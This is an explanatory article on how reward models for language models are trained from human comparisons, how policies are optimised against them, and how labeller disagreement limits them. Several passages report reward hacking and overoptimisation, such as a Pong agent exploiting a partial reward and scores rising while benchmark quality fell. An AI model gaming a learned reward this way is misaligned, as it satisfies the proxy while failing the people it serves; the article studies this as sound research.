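# Reward models for language models: training on human preferences, generalisation, and updating during policy optimisation

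## From human comparisons to a trained language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent and gives it a good deal of knowledge, but predicting text is a different task from answering a request well, and the text contains careless answers as well as good ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for improving the model's answers. People compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

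Reward models are needed because people can judge only a small share of the text a language model produces during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a language model to summarise by having it produce 2 million summaries, but they had only about 60,000 human judgements. That is about one judgement for every thirty summaries, so the reward model had to score summaries that no labeller had compared.

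### Why people compare answers

Asking people to compare outputs can work better than asking for a mark out of ten. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from human judgements of short video clips. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues had a similar problem with text in their early experiments, where people struggled to express fine distinctions as absolute numbers.

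Human inconsistency is only part of the reason. Christiano and colleagues also fitted a reward model to the exact total reward of each clip, supplied by a program instead of a human. On the robotics tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons still worked much better. They attribute this to the wide variation in the size of the reward, which makes the reward itself harder to predict than which of two clips is better. On the Atari games, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label worked consistently better.

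People can also often choose between two answers when writing an ideal one would be much harder, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. However, a comparison doesn't establish whether either answer is good. Lambert points out in a textbook with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the preferred answer may simply be the less wrong of two wrong ones.

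### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. One of these posts will serve as the example prompt. In it, a young man is nervous about his first ever date, a bike ride to the beach the next day, and asks what to bring and what to do.

The developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on summaries that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the resulting model is called a policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt, and it answers by sampling from that distribution. This fine-tuned model is the starting policy for all later optimisation.

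Next, the developers sample two summaries of the post. One, which the paper prints, mentions the poster's date with a girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and both of his questions. Suppose the other, which is invented for this example, mentions only that he is nervous about a date. A labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks the first. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up one preference comparison.

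The reward model takes the post and one summary and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts the model over many thousands of comparisons until the preferred summary tends to get the higher score. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one summary to another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores, so a summary that scores one point higher has a predicted 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

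Labellers take no part in the next stage. The policy generates summaries of many posts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. After this stage, the 6.7-billion-parameter model of Stiennon and colleagues summarised the same post and mentioned that the date was his first ever, that they would cycle there, and that he was nervous, details its supervised predecessor had left out.

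In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same steps to the general requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. They used about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations to train the starting policy, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers to train the reward model, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for policy optimisation. Labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, though these are far from independent.

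### What policy optimisation maximises

Developers rarely maximise the raw score. Write π₀ for the starting policy and π for the policy in training, so that π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to prompt x. The usual training reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score and β is a positive number that the developers choose. If the current policy is about 22,000 times likelier than the starting policy to give some answer, the logarithm of the ratio is 10, and at β = 0.05 the answer loses half a point.

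The average of this log-ratio over answers sampled from the current policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of that policy from the starting policy. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy rarely gave. The penalised objective is therefore the expected score minus β times the KL divergence.

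Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic in style tasks, where labellers judged only the tone of a passage.

How much the penalty restrains depends heavily on β. Liu and colleagues give the policy that would maximise the objective exactly:

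$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If two answers are equally likely under the starting policy and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely as the other under the optimal policy at β = 1. At β = 0.05, it is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million, times as likely. Training usually stops well short of this optimum but moves the policy towards it. At a small β, a one-point error in the score is enough to make a bad answer overwhelmingly likely under the optimal policy.

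In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set β to only 0.001. Their KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than a tenth of a point, and they thought it might be unnecessary. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the starting policy, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen value.

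Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses the penalised reward, a single number per answer, to update the policy's parameters. It trains an additional network, the value function, to estimate the expected reward. It then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to a worse one. PPO also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive for an excessively large change in one update (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

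Group-based methods don't use a value function. *Back to Basics* (2024) introduced one such method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), to RLHF for language models. RLOO samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts from each answer's reward the mean reward of the others. Training then makes an answer more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and then clips much as PPO does. The KL penalty is a separate term in the objective and does not change the individual rewards.

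GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes small differences between reward scores matter more. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the best answer gets an advantage of 4 under RLOO and about 1.6 under GRPO. If the scores were 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06, its advantage would fall to 0.04 under RLOO but stay at about 1.6 under GRPO. Both methods cancel a reward model error that raises every answer's score equally, but not an error in the small differences between similar answers, which GRPO magnifies when all the scores are close together.

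### Scoring a policy that keeps changing

The reward model learns from one policy's answers, and policy optimisation then changes the answers that policy gives. The result is distribution shift, a difference between the data the reward model learned from and the data it has to score. Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019 that the further the policy moves from the model that supplied the comparisons, the less those comparisons cover what the reward model has to judge. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that the starting policy's answers mostly earn low rewards. The reward model has therefore seen few excellent answers, and its scores can diverge from human preferences at the high end of the reward range, which is where training pushes the policy.

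When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the beginning of training on the Atari game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. The reward model had captured part of the goal, and the policy optimised that part. In language models, the general pattern, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, is usually called overoptimisation.

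A KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to the model it started from, but this also limits how much the policy can improve. The other remedy is to change the reward model. Developers train a fixed reward model once and use it throughout policy optimisation. If they work in rounds, they collect comparisons between the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model, optimise the policy against it, and repeat. Within a round, a given answer always gets the same score. The reward model can also change at each step of policy optimisation, in which case the same answer may get different scores at different points in a single run. An online update is any change to the reward model during policy optimisation, whether between rounds or at each step.

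Projects have combined reward-model training and policy optimisation in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues trained the reward model once before policy optimisation and 19 more times during it, pausing policy training whenever labelling fell behind schedule. Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, labelling and reward-model training at the same time, and chose policy-gradient algorithms partly because they work better when the reward changes. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they could repeat the cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimising the policy indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from supervised policies and only some from policies trained with PPO.

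The word "online" refers to different arrangements in different papers. Ziegler and colleagues used it for labels that keep arriving during policy optimisation, and "offline" for labels that come only from the original model. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues called their procedure offline even though they alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, because the labels no longer arrived continuously. Bai and colleagues used "iterated online" for what is essentially retraining in rounds. They acknowledged that this was unconventional, since they trained a new model each time instead of continuing with the old one. In *Back to Basics*, "online samples" are answers that the policy draws during its own training, and the reward model can stay fixed throughout.

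"On-policy" is also used loosely. In reinforcement learning proper, it refers to data from the most recent version of the policy. Lambert notes that for preference data the term often means only that the answers came from the current family of models. Strictly on-policy preference data consists of comparisons between answers from the current policy. A reward model can be several steps, or several weeks, behind that policy.

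### From simulated robots to present use

The method came to language models from robotics and games. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used 900 human comparisons, collected in less than an hour of human time, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to change its style, but training on 60,000 comparisons of summaries produced "smart copiers" that mostly took whole sentences from the source. Stiennon and colleagues worked more closely with their labellers and used larger models. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to general instructions, and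 labellers preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The same year Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained conversational assistants of up to 52 billion parameters and updated both the reward model and the policy roughly every week.

Preference rewards have since lost their central place. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe verifiable rewards as the present standard. With these rewards, a program checks a mathematical result or runs tests on code. The check applies the same criterion however far the policy has moved, and developers can optimise against it for much longer than against a preference reward. For tasks that no program can check, rubrics have become an alternative. A language model judges each answer against the rubric, a written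 list of criteria. Baldo and colleagues cite reports by the Chinese developers DeepSeek and the Kimi team as examples of this practice.

The remaining use for learned preferences is work whose quality people recognise more easily than they can specify. Baldo and colleagues, most of them at the health company Sword Health, train one policy for clinical counselling, using a reward model built on clinical psychologists' preferences, and another for short stories, using one built on readers' preferences. They argue that a rubric can reward only what its writers thought to include. They also cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate model answers with a shared rubric, which weakens the idea that better-drafted criteria would solve the problem. The company has a stake in this approach, but the paper reports that with the reward model alone, the score kept rising in both tasks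 while results on outside benchmarks eventually fell.

It is harder to tell how much the largest laboratories still rely on human comparisons. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and he calls a contract of about half a million dollars, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, small. He writes that AI systems now supply some of the preference labels, but that the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. He also writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

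## How comparisons are turned into a score

Statisticians have used the Bradley–Terry model since 1952 to rank competitors from match results. It gives each competitor i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ), so a team of strength 3 beats a team of strength 1 three times in four. In reward modelling, the competitors are answers to the same prompt, and a match is one person's choice between two of them.

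Each answer is compared far fewer times than a team plays. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that one public contest between chatbots collected an average of more than 26,000 matches for each of its 130 models, more than enough to estimate each model's strength separately. An answer in a preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons, while the theoretical minimum for estimating N separate strengths grows as N log N. A reward model therefore computes the score from the text, so that each comparison also provides information about similar answers.

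### The loss and its gradient

Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and let each answer's strength be e raised to its score. Strengths are then always positive, while scores can take any value. If y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the other one, dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley–Terry fraction by the preferred answer's strength gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

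where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed labels as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so each comparison contributes the loss

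$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

A model that gives both answers the same score predicts that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, so its loss is log 2, about 0.693.

Differentiating the loss with respect to the score gap gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta} = -\left(1 - \sigma(\Delta)\right)$$

The size of the gradient is one minus the probability the model gave to the observed label. Because Δ is the difference between the two scores, a gradient step raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's by the same amount.

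In the earlier example of the Reddit post about the first date, the reward model might score the fuller summary 1.2 and the thinner one 0.4. With a gap of 0.8, the model gives the fuller summary a 0.69 probability of being preferred. The table shows one gradient step of size 0.5 for each possible label, as if training could adjust the two scores directly.

| Summary the labeller preferred | Probability given to that label | Loss | Size of gradient | Fuller summary's new score | Thinner summary's new score |
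|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 1.36 | 0.24 |
| Thinner | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

A surprising label moves the scores more than twice as far as an expected one. This is how the model corrects its mistakes, but it also makes a wrong label more harmful when the model had already ranked the pair correctly.

In practice, a gradient step changes the network's parameters, which are used to score both answers. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest case, where the language model turns each prompt and answer into a fixed list of numbers φ(x, y) (4,096 of them for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters) and the score is a weighted sum of these. Fitting the weights is logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists. Each gradient step adds a multiple of φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) to the weights. This always widens the gap between the two scores,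 though both may move in the same direction. It also changes the score of every other answer, by an amount that depends on how far that answer's list lines up with the difference. If the preferred summary is both more complete and longer, the comparison increases the weight on both completeness and length, and only other comparisons can separate the two effects.

### What the labels leave undetermined

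Adding 10 to the score of every possible summary of a Reddit post leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss stay the same too. The constant can also differ between prompts, so r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit same-prompt comparisons equally well for any function c of the prompt x. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt may therefore be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another.

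Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change the optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, because that policy divides probability among answers to the same prompt. The constant also cancels in RLOO and GRPO. PPO's value function has to learn the constant for each prompt, and until it does, the constant adds noise to the updates. The constant is a bigger problem when scores are compared between prompts. For example, a developer who kept the top tenth of all scored answers as new training data might mostly be selecting prompts with a large constant.

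Ouyang and colleagues centred their reward model's scores by adding a bias, so that answers written by labellers scored 0 on average before policy optimisation began. This gives a score of 0 a rough meaning, but a single bias shifts the scores for all prompts equally and doesn't align them across prompts. Subtracting each prompt's own mean score gives every prompt the same average, but hides any real difference in how well the policy answers them.

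Some developers also divide scores by their standard deviation. The Bradley–Terry loss determines the scale of the scores, since doubling a gap of 0.8 raises the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83. After rescaling, the gaps no longer correspond to the model's predicted probabilities. Rescaling also changes the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. If the standard deviation is 2, dividing by it halves every gap and has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling the penalty coefficient β.

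Comparing answers to different prompts could determine the constants. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons in simulation, using an existing reward model as the labeller, and found that they produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality. It's unclear how far this carries over to human labellers, who would have to decide, for example, whether a good summary of a post is better than a good recipe for soup. A simulated labeller can always answer, but if it was trained only on same-prompt comparisons, its answers depend partly on constants that no data determined.

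### Fitting the network

Developers usually start with a language model that already represents text well. They replace the layer that produces next-token probabilities with a scalar head, a layer that outputs a single number. The head takes as input the network's internal representation at the last token, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only the last position depends on the whole answer. Training adjusts the head and usually the rest of the network too.

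Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including those with 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable and it made PPO require much more compute. In their preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models led to equally strong policies.

Lambert describes a single pass through the comparisons as the most common practice when training reward models. Ouyang and colleagues also used one pass. They found that the model quickly overfitted with repeated passes, fitting its training comparisons better while its loss on held-out comparisons rose. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 per cent made little difference.

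Overfitting also explains how Ouyang and colleagues handled rankings. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass could use the same answer in eight separate updates. This amounted to repeating the data, and the model overfitted within that pass. They solved the problem by putting all the comparisons from one prompt into the same update and averaging their losses:

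$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where K is the number of ranked answers. Held-out accuracy improved a great deal. The method is also cheaper, since the network processes each of the nine answers once instead of once for every comparison. The average gives each prompt equal weight. With a plain sum, a prompt with nine ranked answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four, which yields only six comparisons.

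Averaging still treats the 36 comparisons as separate observations, although they all come from one ranking. The Plackett–Luce model treats the ranking as a sequence of choices, in which the labeller picks the best of all K answers, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of each choice is the chosen answer's strength divided by the total strength of the answers still available. If three answers score 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With two answers, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Lambert gives the early Starling models as an example of Plackett–Luce in use, but writes that none of the many changes to the standard loss has become accepted best practice.

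### Margins and calibration

The standard loss makes no distinction between a narrow preference and an overwhelming one. Many labellers do record the difference, for example by rating answers from 1 to 5, and Meta used such information in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin m from the score gap:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

In Lambert's example, an answer rated 5 beats one rated 2, so the margin m is 3. If the current gap between their reward scores is 0.8, the margin raises the gradient from 0.31 to 0.90, and the gradient stays large until the gap is well beyond 3. Meta dropped the margin from its next generation, Llama 3, because the improvement shrank as it scaled up. Another drawback is that, with a margin, the gap no longer corresponds to the probability that a person prefers one answer over the other.

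A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people agree with it. For example, when it gives an answer a 0.7 probability of being preferred, people choose that answer about 70 per cent of the time. Doubling every score doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it makes a calibrated model overconfident. It also has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL penalty coefficient β.

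In principle, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss produces calibrated scores. If 69 of 100 people prefer the fuller summary, the average loss over their labels is lowest at a score gap of 0.8, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 69%. But most pairs have only one label, and the loss on one label keeps falling however large the gap gets. Other comparisons between similar answers, where labellers chose the other way, keep the gap from growing too large. They have less effect on a network that can memorise individual pairs, which is another reason to stop training after one pass over the data.

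Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, put the restraint into the loss itself. Their model has two outputs per answer. One works like an ordinary score, and the other expresses how much evidence supports it. Together they define a probability distribution over the chance that a person prefers the first answer, and the training loss adds a KL penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a uniform distribution. For a single observed label, the best predicted probability is then

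$$\mu^* = \frac{1 + 1/\lambda}{2 + 1/\lambda}$$

At λ = 1 this is two thirds, the standard Bayesian estimate after one success and no other information. At λ = 0.1 it is 0.92. The gap therefore has a finite target, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Hong and colleagues say that this guarantees protection against overoptimisation, which seems too strong. The theorem limits confidence on each training pair, assuming that the network can set its outputs for that pair freely. It doesn't show that the scores of new answers are right. They also report that their model had lower calibration error on preferences about moral dilemmas than a language model that writes out its verdicts. In that test they put example comparisons in the prompt, reversed a share of the labels, and measured whether the model's choices followed that share. This measures calibration to the supplied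 examples, and a model could do well on it without matching how often people in any population prefer each answer.

Even a well-calibrated model measures large score gaps between answers poorly. Moving a predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.51 takes a change of 0.04 in the gap, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 takes 0.7, so a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 produces a large error in the score. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their theoretical analysis and recommend comparing answers that are fairly close in quality. But they also found that pairs of very similar answers often gave uninformative reward models, so the most useful pairs are presumably neither very similar nor far apart in quality.

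### Preferences that no single score can fit

The Bradley–Terry model can be derived from assumptions about how labellers choose. Suppose a labeller's impression of each answer is its score plus a random error, and the labeller picks the answer with the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. In this derivation, labellers disagree only because of random error, since each answer's score is the same for all of them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader probabilistic reward model, under specific assumptions about the distributions.

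Giving each answer a single score means that the gaps between scores must add up. If people prefer answer A to B 69 per cent of the time, and B to C 69 per cent of the time, each gap is 0.8. The gap between A and C must then be 1.6, which implies that people prefer A to C 83 per cent of the time. Their real preference for A over C may be weaker or stronger than this. Preferences may also be intransitive, with most people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

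Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every labeller is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups judge a detailed summary, a short one and a warm one. From best to worst, the first group ranks them detailed, short, warm; the second ranks them short, warm, detailed; and the third ranks them warm, detailed, short. Two thirds of labellers then prefer detailed to short, two thirds prefer short to warm, and two thirds prefer warm to detailed. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because detailed would have to score higher than short, short higher than warm, and warm higher than detailed. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three summaries the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every comparison, however much data of the same kind is added.

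A score can fit divided preferences perfectly and still lead policy optimisation to exaggerate the majority preference. Suppose 60 per cent of people strongly prefer detailed summaries and 40 per cent strongly prefer short ones. The reward model can't distinguish this population from one in which every person leans slightly towards detail and chooses it 60 per cent of the time, because both give a fitted gap of log 1.5, about 0.41. If both summaries are equally likely under the starting policy, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces detailed summaries 1.5 times as often as short ones, in line with the split in the population. At β = 0.05 the ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, so the policy almost never produces the short summaries that 40 per cent of people prefer.

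The standard loss also has no place for ties, although a labeller who calls two answers equal gives fairly direct evidence that the gap between their scores is near zero. Ouyang and colleagues used a labelling interface that encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, then dropped those ties from training. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, argue that the two-outcome model handles frequent ties and inconsistent labels poorly, and extend Bradley–Terry to include a tie as a possible outcome.

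### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues think that much of the Bradley–Terry apparatus is unnecessary. They argue that developers use a reward model to find good answers and don't need its probabilities, so its scores only have to rank answers by their true quality. Any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves this ranking, even if it makes the predicted probabilities badly wrong.

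One proposal replaces the paired loss with an ordinary classifier. The classifier learns to predict from each answer alone whether that answer won its comparison (label 1) or lost (label 0). The score is the classifier's output before the logistic function, which is the log-odds of winning. In effect, the classifier estimates how often an answer would beat a typical alternative, whereas Bradley–Terry models the result against a particular alternative. This method needs no paired architecture, so developers can use standard tools such as boosted decision trees.

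The experiments covered more than 12,000 set-ups, with six language models and two datasets of requests, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Existing reward models served as gold reward models and supplied the labels. The new reward models were small networks or decision trees that worked from fixed representations of the text. Sun and colleagues judged each new model by best-of-500, in which they drew 500 answers, kept the one that the new model scored highest, and checked its gold score. The classifiers usually did better than Bradley–Terry, and their results worsened less as the researchers added label errors, but Bradley–Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

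This is decent evidence that classifiers can order answers well, but best-of-n can't test whether order alone is enough. It picks the highest-scoring answer regardless of the margin, so an increasing transformation of the scores never changes the result. Sun and colleagues chose best-of-n partly because PPO would have required separate fine-tuning for each of the 12,000 set-ups.

The magnitudes of the scores matter once a policy trains on them. For example, two reward models might rank three equally likely answers identically, but one scores them 1, 2 and 3 while the other scores them 1, 2 and 10. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 1, the optimal policy gives the best answer 67 per cent of the probability under the first model and over 99.9 per cent under the second. GRPO's normalisation removes differences in overall level and scale, but not in spacing. Ignoring the KL penalty, the middle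 answer has an advantage of 0 under the first model, so training leaves its probability unchanged. Under the second model, its advantage is −0.58, so training makes it less likely.

The gaps between scores matter as well as their order, because training stops early, a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, and the policy learns habits that apply across many prompts. Order alone would be enough if the policy could move all its probability to the best answer for each prompt, with no KL penalty. Suppose a bold style produces answers that score 3 half the time and 1 the other half, while a cautious style always scores 1.9. The bold style averages 2, which is higher. Lowering the 1 to 0 keeps the answers in the same order but cuts the bold style's average to 1.5, so the cautious style now has the higher average.

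Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, give a theoretical version of this reply. Because the optimal policy exponentiates the scores, mild errors among high-scoring answers can matter far more than their average size suggests. They therefore judge a reward model by the true reward of the policy it produces, and find that lowering β helps only until the amplified errors outweigh the benefit of stronger optimisation. Their setting is far from a language model, with a two-layer network, Gaussian inputs and noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

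Gaps between scores can also be too small. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the policy's answers to a prompt all have nearly the same penalised reward, the policy's gradient on that prompt nearly vanishes. Dividing every score by ten does not change a reward model's accuracy or its best-of-n choices, but it cuts the variance of the scores a hundredfold and can leave the policy with little to learn from. GRPO's normalisation would undo this rescaling.

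The order-only view therefore looks right for best-of-n and wrong for most policy training. Bradley–Terry's magnitudes may still be wrong, because they depend on the shared-quality assumption and are least certain where the gaps are large. Classifiers also remain an option, since their log-odds have magnitudes that might work just as well. Training policies against both kinds of score, with equal accuracy, would test this, but Sun and colleagues didn't run that experiment.

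Another option is to collect numerical ratings from people directly. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train one model on both a Bradley–Terry loss and a regression task that predicts scores for several objectives. They report that the regression task makes the single preference score harder to exploit on unfamiliar data, and that the comparisons improve the separate objective scores enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to beat a baseline ten times its size.

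## What the labels and the starting model contribute

A reward model gets its knowledge of language and the world from the pretrained network. The comparisons are meant to add a standard of quality, but labellers often disagree, so the comparisons define that standard only roughly. The pretrained network also has biases, which can survive training if few comparisons are relevant to them.

### How often labellers agree

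People often disagree about which of two answers is better. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with researchers on 77 per cent of comparisons between Reddit summaries, and that researchers agreed with one another on 73 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65 per cent on the hardest comparisons to about 80 per cent on the easiest, and reached about 95 per cent on those they had discussed. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from unclear criteria or missed details, though discussion can also make people conform.

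Ziegler and colleagues reported much lower agreement between authors and labellers, at 44 per cent for sentiment and 38 per cent for Reddit summaries. But their labellers picked the best of four texts, so guessing would give only 25 per cent.

The highest agreement figure comes from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five people rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This overstates how far the original raters agreed, because the researchers calculated it after removing the ratings that disagreed most. For each pair they kept the three closest ratings, and they dropped the pair if even these differed by more than 2 points. If five people gave ratings of −3, 1, 1, 2 and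 3, the dataset would keep 1, 1 and 2, and lose the rating from the person who strongly preferred the first answer.

Disagreement limits the accuracy that any reward model can show on a test set. Suppose a share p of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair. Two random labellers then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a perfect reward model, which always picks the more popular answer, matches a random label with probability p. If two labellers agree at an average rate a across the test set, the best possible accuracy lies in the range

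$$a \;\le\; \text{best possible accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

On summaries of news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with one another 66.9 per cent of the time, so a perfect model would match a labeller's choice between 67 and 79 per cent of the time. The upper limit applies if every pair is equally contentious, and the lower limit if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest.

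Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model predicted a labeller's choice between these summaries 66.5 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with one another. With only one label per pair, we can't tell how often it picked the summary that most labellers would prefer. If every pair were equally contentious, it did so 78 per cent of the time. If labellers were evenly split on two thirds of the pairs, it did so on about 99 per cent of the others.

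### Mistakes and differences in taste

Random mistakes matter less as the number of comparisons grows, because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested this by simulating 300,000 labels with a Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6 per cent of them differ from the noiseless label. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that noisy labels need more comparisons before the trend becomes clear. Collecting several labels for the same pair also helps; in the Reddit project, for example, a majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

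If people want different things, more labels only measure their disagreement more precisely. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets by hand to find out why annotators disagreed. Annotators differed in the length and layout they preferred. Some requests depended on personal taste, and some answers suited readers with a particular background or goal. Annotators also disagreed about whether a model should refuse a request, and about which of two refusals was better. Filtering like HelpSteer3's removes such cases along with careless ratings.

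Another option is to keep the split as a soft label. If two of three annotators prefer the first answer, the training target is a probability of 0.67, whereas a majority label would count the pair as a certain win. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares models trained on each kind of label with models that also predict a standard deviation for each answer's score. Soft labels require several annotations per pair, and the four public datasets the paper used contained only about 8,000 to 40,000 pairs each. Soft labels stop the model from treating a split as unanimity, but the model still has to represent the split with a single score per answer.

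Software can estimate how many labels are wrong, but it does not reliably distinguish mistakes from disagreement. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier assigns a low probability. It flagged 3.6 per cent of the labels in HelpSteer (an earlier NVIDIA dataset), 39 per cent in the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, and 48 per cent in a dataset from online forums.

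These rates probably overstate the number of mistakes. Pan and colleagues treat preference learning as predicting a value for each answer without seeing the alternative, so a good answer that was rejected in favour of an excellent one could look mislabelled even if the labeller chose correctly. A classifier may also flag a label because the annotator had unusual taste or because the classifier is weak.

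### What more comparisons add

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of training comparisons raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend continued, going from 64,000 comparisons to a million would add only about 4 points.

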